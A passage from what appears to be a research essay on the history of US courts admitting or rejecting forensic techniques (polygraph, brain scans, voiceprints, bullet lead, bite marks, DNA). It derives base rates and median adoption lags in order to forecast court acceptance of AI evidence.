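| Scores at parole and sentencing | 1923; 1928 for Burgess's tool | By 1934, Illinois parole | No admissibility ruling needed | By 2010, Indiana, for sentencing | Widespread by 2026, without admissibility rulings | 2016, Wisconsin | Parole and probation officials, under relaxed evidence rules |
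| Actuarial scores in sex-offender commitment trials | 1990s | Late 1990s | By 2001 | By 2001, New Jersey | About 2005 | 2002, Illinois, vacated in 2005 | The state, through expert psychologists |

Illinois first used these tools 76 years before Indiana approved them, but parole officials never needed a court's permission, and the tools reached sentencing much later. The gap therefore does not measure judicial caution, and including it in an average for courtroom evidence would badly distort the average.

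An AI system that rates defendants for bail or sentencing could follow the first route and affect thousands of cases before any court tests its accuracy. A forecaster should therefore watch agencies' purchases and new legislation rather than admissibility rulings. The commitment cases are a better comparison for an AI prediction that an expert presents at trial. They suggest that courts can approve a method within a few years if many professionals already use it and the other side calls no expert.

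## Techniques that courts refused or later dropped

Of the nine techniques counted here, four became routine evidence and stayed in good standing: fingerprints, DNA profiling, radar and breath testing. The other five failed: the polygraph, brain-scan lie detection, voice spectrograms, bullet-lead analysis and bite-mark comparison. The failures are easy to overlook because a successful technique produces thousands of cases, while a failed one may leave only a few rulings that lawyers seldom need to look up. A forecast based only on the four successes would wrongly suggest that courts accept every new technique sooner or later.

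Four out of nine isn't a true base rate either, because these are well-known failures and nobody has a full list of the techniques that lawyers considered but never offered. But it shows how much the choice of cases can change the answer, and the same mistake distorts estimates of adoption speed. The date of the count also matters, since bullet-lead and bite-mark evidence would both have looked like successes in 1990.

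### The polygraph

A polygraph examiner records a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweating during questioning. Some questions concern the crime, some are neutral, and some ask about wrongdoing in general. The examiner compares the reactions and gives an opinion on whether the person is lying. Marston's test, which the court in Frye refused in 1923, measured only blood pressure.

Most courts kept refusing lie detector evidence, but some states admitted it if both sides had agreed in advance, which Arizona's supreme court approved in 1962. New Mexico's supreme court dropped the need for agreement in 1975. By 1998, New Mexico was the only state that generally admitted lie detector results without agreement or significant restriction, according to Thomas (1998) in *United States v. Scheffer*. The state's supreme court reviewed the science again in 2004 and kept its rule.

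The defendant in *Scheffer* was Edward Scheffer, an American airman working as an informant on drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the result came back, took an Air Force polygraph test. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he must have taken it unknowingly and wanted to support this with the polygraph result. Military Rule of Evidence 707 banned all polygraph evidence. That rule is unrelated to the draft federal Rule 707 on machine output.

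The Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence 8 to 1, according to CBS News' *Justices Uphold Lie-Detector Ban*. Justice Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus" that polygraphs were reliable. Some researchers put their accuracy at about 87%, while others thought them little better than tossing a coin. The decision allowed a total ban but did not require one, and four of the eight justices in the majority doubted that such a ban was wise. By then, two federal appeals courts had relied on Daubert to drop their automatic bans and let trial judges decide, while another had reaffirmed its ban.

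The Defense Department carried out more than 400,000 polygraph examinations between 1981 and 1997. Thomas answered that these were mostly for screening personnel, where a mistake has less severe consequences than in a criminal trial. Officials also use facial recognition heavily but almost never as proof in court, though mainly because prosecutors choose not to offer it.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Steven Laken, the head of the company Cephos, claimed he could use it to tell whether someone was lying. His best-known subject was Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies billed the government for psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged Semrau with fraud, and he wanted a jury to hear that a scan supported his claim of good faith.

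Laken scanned Semrau twice in December 2009. The first scan, about billing codes, indicated that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second, about a different set of charges, indicated that he was lying. Laken blamed the second result on fatigue and scanned him again on the same topic two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

In September 2012, the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of fMRI lie-detection evidence in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, which Stranch (2012) described as the first American criminal case to decide whether such evidence was admissible. Laken, who had tested Semrau, reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, but his later study found 71%, and another study recognised truthful people as truthful only 6% of the time. Stranch pointed out that with so many false alarms, an examiner could justify retesting anyone until they passed. The volunteers in the studies had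 pretended to steal a ring or a watch, usually for a small reward if they fooled the scanner. None was older than 50, while Semrau was 63 and facing prison.

A more basic problem was that the error rate might not be measurable outside a laboratory. Researchers could check results against which volunteers took the ring, but only Semrau knew whether he had meant to defraud anyone. As a separate ground for exclusion, the court found the scans more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. Prosecutors had not known about the test beforehand, so Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself. The result also covered his answers as a whole, so he could have lied on a crucial question and still passed. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right given what was then known about the method, which leaves open the possibility that courts could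 admit a better method.

### Voice spectrograms

In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, claimed that trained examiners could identify speakers almost without error from spectrograms, which are graphs of the sound frequencies in a short stretch of speech. But in his experiments the examiners knew that the right speaker was always among the choices. When police have a recording of a threatening phone call, the caller may not be among their suspects.

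A military appeals court approved voiceprint evidence in 1967. A federal trial judge in the District of Columbia also admitted it in *United States v. Raymond* (1972), taking the scientific critics to mean that Kersta had not proved his claims, rather than that the technique could not work. The appeals court disagreed in 1974, holding that the method lacked general acceptance. Courts elsewhere were just as divided. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999, of which 22 admitted the evidence and 15 excluded it. Saks found that the result depended heavily on whether judges consulted anyone besides voiceprint examiners.

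In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the method, which led to the National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979). According to Koenig, an FBI agent who summarised the report for police officers, the committee objected to likening voices to fingerprints mainly because a person says the same word slightly differently every time, while a fingerprint does not change. Researchers had measured error rates under only a few of the conditions found in real cases. The committee asked that experts explain these limits to the jury, but it did not tell courts to exclude the evidence.

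Even so, the FBI stopped using spectrograms in court, though it kept using them in investigations until 2011. Other examiners continued to testify, but in fewer and fewer cases. In 2003, after a long hearing in United States v. Angleton, a federal judge in Texas excluded the defence's spectrogram evidence because error rates were unknown and varied widely with conditions. Morrison and Thompson found no later reported case in which such evidence survived a Daubert challenge. Courts in Louisiana, Michigan and Vermont also excluded it between 2003 and 2009.

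Courts' rejection of the old method left open whether they would admit its replacement. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case offered testimony that relied partly on automatic speaker recognition software. The judge held an extensive hearing, but the defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled.

### Bullet lead

FBI chemists compared bullets from crime scenes with suspects' ammunition by measuring traces of elements such as antimony, copper and arsenic. If the amounts matched, an examiner might testify that the bullets came from the same batch of lead, or even the same box. The FBI had tried the idea while investigating President Kennedy's assassination, and courts were admitting such testimony by the early 1980s.

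Comparative bullet-lead analysis used sound chemistry, but examiners drew an unsound conclusion from it. In 2004 a National Research Council committee estimated that one uniform batch of lead could make from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, so a suspect's bullets might match those of a very large number of other buyers. The FBI, the only important laboratory doing these examinations, ended them in September 2005. It had done them in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, fewer than a fifth of which led to testimony at trial. Maryland's highest court ruled the evidence inadmissible the following year. There seems to be no reliable count of the wrongful convictions it contributed to.

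### Bite marks

In February 1974 someone strangled Lovey Benovsky in her California home and left what looked like tooth marks on her nose. Walter Marx, who rented a room from her at weekends, became a suspect. He spent weeks in jail for refusing to let a dentist take a cast of his teeth. Investigators exhumed Benovsky's body more than six weeks after her burial and took a cast of the wound. Three dentists testified that Marx had bitten her.

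Kaus (1975), in *People v. Marx*, conceded that there was "no established science" of identifying people from bite marks and found no evidence of systematic experiments, but he approved the testimony anyway. He thought the Frye test was for methods that a judge or jury must take on faith, such as lie detectors, voice spectrograms, breath tests and radar. In this case the trial judge, sitting without a jury, could compare the models and photographs for himself. But a judge can see a resemblance without knowing how many other people's teeth would fit the wound equally well.

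The case was also unusually favourable to the technique. One of the dentists called the bite among the deepest and most distinct ever recorded in human skin, and another had refused to give a firm opinion on the bite marks he had seen before. The trial judge said he might have had a reasonable doubt if the bite mark had been the only evidence. Later courts cited the decision in cases with much fainter marks.

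Four dentists helped convict the serial killer Ted Bundy in 1979, which made bite-mark evidence famous. Morgan (2024) reports in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* that all four later contributed to wrongful convictions in other cases, and counts at least 27 wrongful convictions associated with bite-mark errors. Nobody knows how many cases used bite-mark evidence, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count.

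One of those convictions led to the first official call for a ban. A Texas jury convicted Steven Chaney of murder in 1987 after a dentist testified that the chance someone else had left the bite mark was one in a million. By the time Chaney challenged the verdict, the dentist would no longer give that testimony, and the state conceded that the bite mark "no longer proves anything" (*But most of all we have bite mark*, 2018). Chaney left prison in October 2015, and Texas's highest criminal court declared him innocent three years later.

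The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Minutes from February 11, 2016 Bite Mark Analysis Panel Meeting* (2016) show that the panel reviewing his case had asked forensic dentists for research supporting the method. The panel was particularly troubled by a study of whether examiners agreed that an injury was a bite mark at all. It voted unanimously for a moratorium, and the full commission endorsed one the next day. The commission cannot enforce a ban, as Fox News' *Texas recommends court ban on bite mark evidence* (2016) noted, but Morgan says Texas courts have followed its advice.

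Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Bitemark Analysis*, reviewed about 400 publications for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found no adequate support for any of the method's three assumptions: that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records it accurately, and that examiners can interpret the mark. They also noted that a British dentist had warned in 1960 that courts should never admit identifications from tooth marks in flesh. NIST (2023) made only minor changes in the final version.

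In the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, forensic dentists replied that the reviewers lacked expertise in their field. They accepted that it was uncertain how accurately skin records a bite, but argued that a good mark could still rule out a suspect. Their professional board no longer allows members to declare a match. Experiments found large and unpredictable distortion even in bite marks on cadavers, which should be easier to read than those in real cases. This distortion casts doubt on exclusions as well as matches.

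Courts outside Texas have been slower to act. Michigan's supreme court sent back two convictions, in 1999 and 2002, over doubts about the testimony in those particular cases, according to Michigan Courts' *Bite-Mark Evidence*. The Justice Speakers Institute describes a successful Frye challenge in which the court found no scientific consensus, so Morgan's June 2024 statement that no American court had ruled bite marks inadmissible may be too strong. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit refused to reopen an Ohio murder conviction that had relied on a bite-mark match, reasoning that otherwise "most convictions involving forensic evidence would never be final". In July 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Charles McCrory, an Alabama prisoner, although the bite-mark expert in his case had recanted.

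The intervals in the table run from the first known admission. Two techniques have no interval because courts never generally accepted them.

| Technique | What it claimed to show | First admission | Withdrawal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Whether someone is lying | By 1962, by agreement | Refused from 1923; total ban upheld in 1998 | None |
| Brain scan | Whether someone is lying | None known | Refused in 2012 | None |
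| Voice spectrogram | Who is speaking | 1967 | 1979, by the FBI; 2003, *Angleton* | 12; 36 |
| Bullet lead | Whether bullets share a source | By the early 1980s | 2005, by the FBI | More than 20 |
| Bite mark | Whose teeth made a wound | 1975 | 2016, in Texas only | 41 |

### Why the polygraph failed where weaker techniques succeeded

The polygraph's unreliability cannot fully explain why courts rejected it. Judges gave unreliability as a reason in both *Scheffer* and *Semrau*, but courts admitted bite-mark and bullet-lead evidence when nobody had measured how often examiners were wrong, and in *Barefoot v. Estelle* the Supreme Court allowed psychiatric predictions that were wrong most of the time.

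Justice Stevens, the only dissenter from Thomas's opinion, cited a 1978 experiment that compared the polygraph with accepted kinds of evidence. Researchers divided 80 volunteers into 20 groups of four. In each group, one person took an envelope to a doorkeeper, signed a receipt and collected a package. Experts then tried to identify that person from fingerprints on the envelope, handwriting on the receipt or polygraph tests, and the doorkeeper tried from photographs. Stevens gave the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of groups.

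| Method | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Handwriting | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Eyewitness | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Fingerprints | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The experiment was small, and its design favored the polygraph. Choosing the most suspicious of four people is easier than deciding whether one defendant is lying, and the volunteers had little to lose. The fingerprint examiner also made no mistakes, and an inconclusive result does much less harm than a false one. Still, the eyewitness row makes it hard to believe that courts were simply excluding the least accurate evidence.

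The other explanation is that lie detection threatened the jury's job of deciding who is telling the truth. Thomas quoted an older ruling that "the jury is the lie detector", and worried that jurors would defer to an expert who seemed infallible. This explanation fits the early decisions well, since courts rejected both techniques for judging truthfulness from the start but initially admitted all three that dealt with voices, bullets and teeth.

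As a statement of law, though, it had little support. Four justices joined that part of the opinion and the other five rejected it. Justice Kennedy pointed out that the federal rules generally let experts give opinions on the issue the jury must decide. New Mexico's juries have heard polygraph evidence for half a century. Courts also ruled 15 times against voice spectrograms, which have nothing to do with truthfulness.

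Admission by agreement counts against both explanations, because an agreement does not make a test more accurate or less of a threat to the jury. It does make both sides accept the risk of a bad result before the test takes place, which answers the complaint in *Semrau* that the defendant could have kept a failed test secret.

On balance, concern for the jury's role better explains which techniques courts admitted, and evidence about errors better explains which ones courts or laboratories later dropped. Five techniques are too few to be confident of this, especially since the cases also differed in who offered the evidence and which experts the courts relied on. The defence offered the evidence in *Frye*, *Scheffer*, *Semrau* and *Angleton*, whereas prosecutors offered the bullet-lead evidence and most of the bite-mark evidence. The *Frye* court asked what physiologists and psychologists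 thought of Marston's test, while courts judging bite marks have mostly relied on the board that certifies bite-mark examiners.

An AI system meant to detect lies from a face or voice would face both objections that led courts to reject the polygraph. As in *Semrau*, it would also be hard to test on real cases, because someone other than the speaker has to know the truth. Any assessment of the system should start from those refusals, even if the software scores well in a laboratory.

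## What sped admission up and what held it back

No single condition explains why courts approved some techniques within a few years and refused others for a century. The table lists what helped and hindered each technique. It separates early obstacles from later ones because a forecaster at the time would have known only about the early ones.

"State" means that police used the technique or prosecutors offered it. "Analogy" means that judges or experts likened it to something already accepted. "Number" means that its output looks like a plain measurement, and "precedent" means that later courts copied an early approval. "Dispute" means that scientists openly disagreed, "jury's role" refers to the complaint that the technique does the jury's job, and "opponent" means a challenger with money or experts.

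| Technique | Reception | Helped | Hindered at the start | Hindered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Approved 1911, routine about 1930 | State, analogy, no defence expert, precedent | None | Dispute, errors |
| DNA profiling | Approved 1988, routine about 1997 | State, number, no defence expert, some statutes | None | Dispute, secrecy, errors, opponent |
| DNA mixture software | Approved 2012, still contested | State, analogy, number, precedent | Secrecy | Dispute, errors, opponent |
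| Police radar | Approved 1955, routine about 1960 | State, analogy, number, no defence expert, precedent | None | Errors |
| Breath testing | Approved by 1950, routine about 1970 | State, statutes, number | Dispute | Secrecy, errors, opponent |
| Risk scores in commitment trials | Approved by 2001, routine about 2005 | State, analogy, number, no defence expert, precedent | Dispute | None |
| Facial recognition | Not approved by 2026 | State, but only for leads | Dispute, secrecy | Errors |
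| Voice spectrograms | Approved 1967, then courts split | State, analogy | Dispute | Dispute |
| Bullet lead | Admitted by the early 1980s, dropped 2005 | State, number | None | Dispute |
| Bite marks | Approved 1975, Texas moratorium 2016 | State, precedent | None | Dispute, errors |
| Polygraph | Refused 1923 | None | Dispute, jury's role, opponent | Dispute |
| Brain scans | Refused 2012 | None | Dispute, jury's role, errors, opponent | None |

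Courts admitted all five techniques that met no serious obstacle at the start. Two of them, bullet lead analysis and bite mark comparison, later proved unsound.

Twelve techniques are too few to separate the effects of this many factors, especially since several usually occur together. The best evidence of cause comes from cases where the technique stayed the same and one condition changed.

### Whether the defence was prepared

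DNA profiling shows most clearly how opposing experts affected admission. In October 1988 a Florida court approved DNA evidence from the company Lifecodes in a case where the defence called no scientist. Ten months later a New York judge excluded a Lifecodes match because the geneticist Eric Lander had testified for the defence. Rulings on voice spectrograms also depended on whether judges heard from anyone besides practising examiners.

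Most defendants have had no expert. Groscup, Penrod and Studebaker (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, coded 693 criminal appeals over expert evidence from 1988 to 1998. The side appealing, nearly always the defendant, had no expert in 66% of them, while the prosecution had none in about 20%. A lack of challenges can also add to a technique's reputation. Mnookin told the Los Angeles Times, in *Accuracy of Fingerprints Now on Trial*, that fingerprinting "came to be seen as especially authoritative" because nobody disputed it.

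The challenges to fingerprints after 1999 do not fit this pattern. The defence was well prepared, yet nearly forty judges in a row admitted the evidence. The difference is probably timing, since critics of DNA evidence reached court within a year of its first appellate approval, while critics of fingerprints took 88 years. Opposition seems to matter far more before courts have committed themselves to accepting a technique.

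### How courts copy one another

Firearms identification shows how later courts can turn an early ruling into a general rule. In 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" for a police officer to claim that a bullet came from a particular Colt. A few years later, in Evans v. Commonwealth, the examiner Calvin Goddard testified that he had needed only one test to match a bullet to the defendant's pistol. Kentucky's highest court allowed this as a lay opinion, not an expert one. Courts elsewhere nevertheless relied on Evans to admit firearms experts, and by the 1970s and 1980s they often cited it without further discussion, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023).

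That essay draws on a database of more than 300 rulings, with 20 or fewer from each decade before the 2000s. When Judge Nancy Gertner considered a challenge in 2005, she noted that "every single court post-Daubert has admitted this testimony", sometimes without a hearing. Despite serious doubts, she also admitted the testimony, barring only the claim that no other gun could have fired the shells.

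Federal judges reasoned similarly about fingerprints. In United States v. Crisp (2003), the Fourth Circuit took into account the technique's acceptance among experts and "in the courts as well," according to Bloomberg Law. This reasoning is circular because the earlier courts had measured nothing. Garrett and Fabricant, in *The Myth of the Reliability Test*, collected 229 state criminal cases that discussed the reliability requirement in Rule 702 or its state equivalents. The judges always admitted the evidence, mostly by citing precedent or the expert's qualifications.

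The first court to approve a technology has no earlier approval to copy, and later courts don't always follow its ruling. Some courts approved DNA profiling and voice spectrograms early, but others soon refused to follow them. The evidence is therefore stronger that precedent makes admission routine and keeps it routine than that it causes early success.

### Sponsors, statutes, analogies and numbers

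When government agencies use a technique, they supply trained witnesses and a steady stream of cases, but courts may still refuse to admit it. The Defense Department ran hundreds of thousands of polygraph tests while military courts were refusing to admit the results. Injured plaintiffs, not police, brought most X-rays to court, and judges in many states admitted them within nine years.

Statutes have mostly followed the courts or met resistance from them. Breath testing had the most help from legislatures and still took about thirty years to become routine, while radar had little help and took eleven. Minnesota's supreme court resisted a DNA statute for years. Statutes had more effect on how many tests were done and on sentencing than on admission. In sentencing, legislators could require risk scores without a ruling on admissibility.

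Analogy to a trusted older method has a better record, since it helped both DNA software and palm prints. But a judge who wants to admit a technology can usually find a comparison. Supporters of voice spectrograms compared them to fingerprints, and courts still split on whether to admit them.

Whether a technique's output looks like a measurement explains little about its admission. Courts admitted fingerprints and bite marks without numbers but rejected polygraphs and brain scanners, which are measuring instruments. In the DNA disputes, courts usually objected to the number.

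### Which obstacles mattered

Of the factors that may have slowed admission, scientific dispute has the strongest evidence. Courts split over DNA statistics and voice spectrograms because scientists disagreed about them, and refusals to admit DNA evidence largely ended when the scientists settled their dispute. Illinois approved risk scores in commitment trials despite a dispute, but only after deciding that the relevant experts were the people who used the scores.

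Once a technique is established, criticism tends to limit what experts may say rather than keep them from testifying. More than half of the firearms rulings came after a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report criticised the method. Most judges still let examiners testify, but many restricted how they could word their conclusions. In a 2019 murder case in Washington, D.C., Judge Todd Edelman allowed an examiner to say at most that the defendant's gun could not be excluded. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), the full study behind the database, questions whether such wording tells jurors enough about the method's limits.

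Secrecy has led to delays and disclosure orders but few exclusions. Breath testers and DNA software both remained admissible after disputes over their source code. The objection about the jury's role applies to only two rows of the table. In both, the defence offered the evidence and scientists doubted it, so the objection's separate effect is unknown.

Errors that come to light have usually discredited a laboratory or a batch of results without discrediting the technique itself. Many errors are never discovered. In *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking a forensic witness how his error rate could be zero, and the witness replying that every defendant he had testified against had been convicted.

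Edelman's ruling shows that scrutiny can expose errors. In a later double-murder case before him, the city's laboratory had reported that the cartridges at both scenes had been fired by one gun. Prosecutors, perhaps worried about how he would view this finding, asked independent examiners to check it, and they concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own staff then agreed, but its managers reported the result as "inconclusive". The laboratory lost its accreditation, and its firearms unit closed.

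### Do the legal tests change what judges do?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether Frye or Daubert is stricter. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. The judges found the most useful factor to be general acceptance, which is the Frye standard. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of error rates, and about as few did so for falsifiability, meaning whether a test could prove a claim wrong.

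Training may help, though the evidence is weaker. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College (*Judges and forensic science education*, 2021). Judges with more training took a more active view of their gatekeeping role, but they did not rate forensic methods differently. Judges who sign up for courses may also have been more interested in the subject beforehand.

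The opinions that Groscup and colleagues coded are consistent with the 2001 survey. Trial judges admitted 75.4% of the disputed experts before Daubert and 72.2% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Appeals courts wrote far more about Daubert and far less about Frye, but they still averaged only about seven words on error rates, in opinions that averaged more than 5,000 words. The seven-word average includes the many opinions that never mentioned error rates.

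Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter*, looked instead at lawyers' behaviour in lawsuits over injuries and other civil wrongs. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert has applied since 1993. If Daubert is tougher on plaintiffs' experts, defendants in Frye states have an extra reason to move their cases. They lose that reason when the state adopts Daubert, so they should then move fewer cases.

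After Connecticut switched to Daubert in 1997, the share of cases moved to federal court stayed at about 0.3%. The change was not statistically significant when compared with a neighbouring part of New York, which kept Frye. Cheng and Yoon then compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000, allowing for differences between states and years. They estimated that adopting Daubert changed the share by 0.005 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.17.

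That interval is wide enough to include a fall of 0.18 points, more than half of Connecticut's rate, so the study does not rule out a sizeable effect. Later research on removal rates found one. The choice of test can also matter for a single technique, as when New Jersey's move away from Frye helped French Lee's lawyers win a hearing on fingerprints. Even so, the name of a state's test looks like a weak predictor of whether its criminal courts will admit a technique.

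### Civil and criminal cases

Who challenges the expert seems to matter more. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) examined opinions citing Daubert from July 1993 to August 1999, including all the criminal cases and a large random sample of the federal civil ones.

| Courts | Defence challenges to prosecution experts | Challenges the prosecution lost | Civil defendants' success against plaintiffs' experts |
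|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals | 67 | 6 (9%) | Nearly two-thirds |
| Federal trial | 12 | 1, in part (8%) | Nearly two-thirds |
| State, mostly appeals | 211 | 50 (24%) | 40% |

Only one of the six federal appeals, about a portable roadside breath test, led to a reversal because the method itself was unreliable. When defendants argued in federal appeals that judges had wrongly excluded defense experts, they lost 44 of 54 times.

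These figures do not prove a double standard. As Risinger acknowledged, prosecutors may have offered better evidence. Counts based on appeals also favour the prosecution because they leave out acquittals. Relying on appeals also skews the most striking figure from Groscup and colleagues, that trial judges had admitted 95.8% of prosecution experts and 7.8% of defence experts, because defendants rarely appeal over an expert they were allowed to call.

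Better evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the history of bite marks and bullet lead. Money is plausibly part of it. A drug company facing thousands of claims can pay for rival experts and new studies, while most criminal defendants cannot. Groscup and colleagues found no difference in admission between defendants with private lawyers and those with public defenders, but they did not measure spending on experts.

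The gap was much narrower in state courts, which try most crimes. A forecaster who used only the federal figures would probably underestimate the chance of a successful defence challenge. But the state figure may overstate that chance in states that follow Rule 702, given what Garrett and Fabricant found there.

### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Mickus (2025) reports in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* that federal appeals courts have embraced the December 2023 amendment to Rule 702. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, by Mickus, Gray and colleagues, reports that arguably ten circuits apply it as intended. Mickus is a law firm partner and co-chairs a Lawyers for Civil Justice committee on the rule.

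Counts of trial rulings show less change. *Patent damages* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, covers 1,314 rulings on damages experts in patent cases since 2015. Judges excluded or limited about 46% of challenged experts in 2024, up from 41% in each of the previous two years. With about 160 rulings a year, that difference could easily be chance. Some judges in other civil cases have said they would have ruled the same way under the old text.

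There seems to be no similar count for criminal cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found in a 2024 review that courts were setting a slightly higher standard for experts on toolmarks, the scratches that guns and tools leave. In *US v. Graham* (2024), the judge allowed a toolmark examiner to testify but, because of the amendment, ordered her to use only the Justice Department's approved wording. So far the amendment seems to have reinforced courts' existing habit of limiting what forensic experts say.

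### Did courts speed up because techniques improved?

Later techniques may have won approval faster partly because they were better. DNA profiling had a firmer scientific basis than fingerprinting did in 1911, and it won appellate approval about a year after American laboratories began using it, compared with nine years for fingerprints. But better laboratory standards and population research cannot explain that first approval, because they came later. The Florida court approved DNA profiling before the New York hearing exposed the faults in Lifecodes' work.

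They do help explain why DNA became routine by about 1997. Laser speed guns are an even clearer case. A New Jersey judge refused their readings in 1996, then accepted them two years later after new tests. In both cases, judges had first demanded better evidence.

Courts admitted firearms identification for decades with almost no validation research. *The Admissibility of Firearms and Toolmarks Expert Testimony* (Agar, 2022) traces a series of studies from 2009 onward. Judges imposed most of their limits on the evidence during and after those years. In 2016 the president's science advisers considered only one of the existing studies well designed, and it found a false match in about 1 in 100 comparisons. In a later study, examiners who looked at the same bullets or cartridge cases twice changed their conclusions 21% to 38% of the time. The research gave defence lawyers specific weaknesses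 to raise, which they had lacked before.

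## Turning the timelines into base rates

For the six techniques with reasonably firm American dates for both first use and first appellate approval, the median gap is eight and a half years. About three-quarters of the techniques with known outcomes won approval from at least one appeals court. Both figures come from a small set of mostly famous cases and depend on judgement calls about dates, so a forecaster needs to see how they were calculated before relying on them.

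### The completed table of milestones

The table covers fourteen techniques. All dates are American except publication dates, which can come from any country. "By" means no later than that year. The table omits risk scores used at parole and sentencing because judges never had to rule on their admissibility.

| Technique | First publication | First use | First admission | First appellate approval | Routine admission | First serious later restriction |
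|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1839 | About 1849 | By 1857 | 1860 | 1880s to 1905 | 1877 |
| X-ray images | 1896 | Unknown | By 1905 | By 1905 | By 1936 | Unknown |
| Fingerprints | 1880 | 1902 | By 1911 | 1911 | About 1930 | 2005 |
| Polygraph | By 1921 | 1921 | By 1962, by agreement | 1962, by agreement; 1975, New Mexico only | Not by 2026 | Mostly refused since 1923 |
| Breath testing | 1927 | 1938 | By 1939 | 1950 | About 1970 | 1984 |
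| Police radar | By 1947 | 1947 | By 1953 | 1955 | About 1960 | 1978 |
| Voice spectrograms | 1962 | Unknown | By 1967 | 1967 | Not by 2026 | 1974 |
| Bullet lead | Unknown | Unknown | By the early 1980s | Unknown | Unknown | 2005 |
| Bite marks | Unknown | Unknown | By 1975 | 1975 | Unknown | 2016 |
| DNA profiling | 1985 | About 1987 | 1986 or 1987 | 1988 | About 1997 | 1989 |
| Risk scores in commitment trials | 1990s | About 1998 | By 2001 | By 2001 | About 2005 | 2002 |
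| Facial recognition | By 2001 | 2001 | Reportedly by 2011 | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 | None |
| Brain scans | Unknown | None by a public agency | None known | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 | None |
| DNA mixture software | Unknown | By 2012 | By 2012 | 2012 | Not by 2026 | 2016 |

Some of these dates rest on little evidence. The publication date for radar comes from a November 1947 issue of the magazine *Radio-Craft*, which described the Connecticut police's speed meter (*1947 Police Radar* (2022)). The date for routine use of X-rays is the date of an Idaho decision that said witnesses no longer needed to vouch for the technique. The New Jersey Supreme Court quoted that decision in its radar case.

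Breath testing shows how far the appellate record can lag behind the trial courts. Indiana Public Media's *The New Year Marked 80 Years Since Indy's Original Breathalyzer* (2019) reports that Indianapolis police first used the Drunkometer on 31 December 1938. A September 1939 newspaper item, *Use of Drunk-O-Meter*, reported that courts had generally held its results admissible. Harger, the device's inventor, wrote in *Some Practical Aspects of Chemical Tests for Intoxication* (1944) that most American courts accepted chemical tests, which also included blood and urine tests.

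The first appellate rulings went against breath testing. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected it in June 1949 (*People v. Morse*). That September, the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division ordered a new trial because a doctor had weighed part of the apparatus on a pharmacist's scale that was probably about twenty times too coarse (*State v. Hunter*). The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals approved breath testing in *McKay v. State*, which later courts date to either 1950 or 1951. At the end of 1949, the table would have listed breath testing as refused.

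The entry for the first admission of facial recognition is the weakest. Forensic Photoshop's *first biometrics used to sentence* (2011) reposted a report that a California judge had allowed facial recognition in the murder trial of Charles Heard. Even if the report is right, a trial ruling does not count as appellate approval.

### Median lags

| Technique | Years from first use to appellate approval | Years from first publication to appellate approval |
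|---|---|---|
| DNA profiling | 1 | 3 |
| Risk scores in commitment trials | About 3 | Unknown |
| Police radar | 8 | At least 8 |
| Fingerprints | 9 | 31 |
| Photographs | 11 | 21 |
| Breath testing | 12 | 23 |

The six lags from first use run from 1 to 12 years. The middle two are 8 and 9, so the median is 8.5.

Courts look much slower when the delay is measured from a technique's publication instead of its first use. For the five techniques with both dates, the median rises from 9 years to 21, and the range becomes 3 to 31. Adding X-rays (at most 9 years) and voice spectrograms (5 years), which have no known date of first use, brings the publication-based median back down to 9. Medians from different starting points are comparable only when they cover the same techniques.

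These lags also measure only the time until one court accepted each technology. Trial courts in four states had admitted DNA matches by April 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DNA fingerprints*, and courts in 38 states had done so by January 1990. Fingerprint evidence took eighteen years to go from its first appellate approval to rulings in sixteen states.

### Techniques still waiting

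The median of 8.5 years ignores the polygraph and facial recognition, which have waited longer than any of the six. The Kaplan–Meier formula lets censored cases like these, whose waits have not ended, count for as long as anyone has observed them:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over the event times up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of techniques still unapproved t years after first use. An event time is a number of years after first use at which at least one technique was approved. For each event time, d is the number of techniques approved then, and n is the number still waiting for approval just before.

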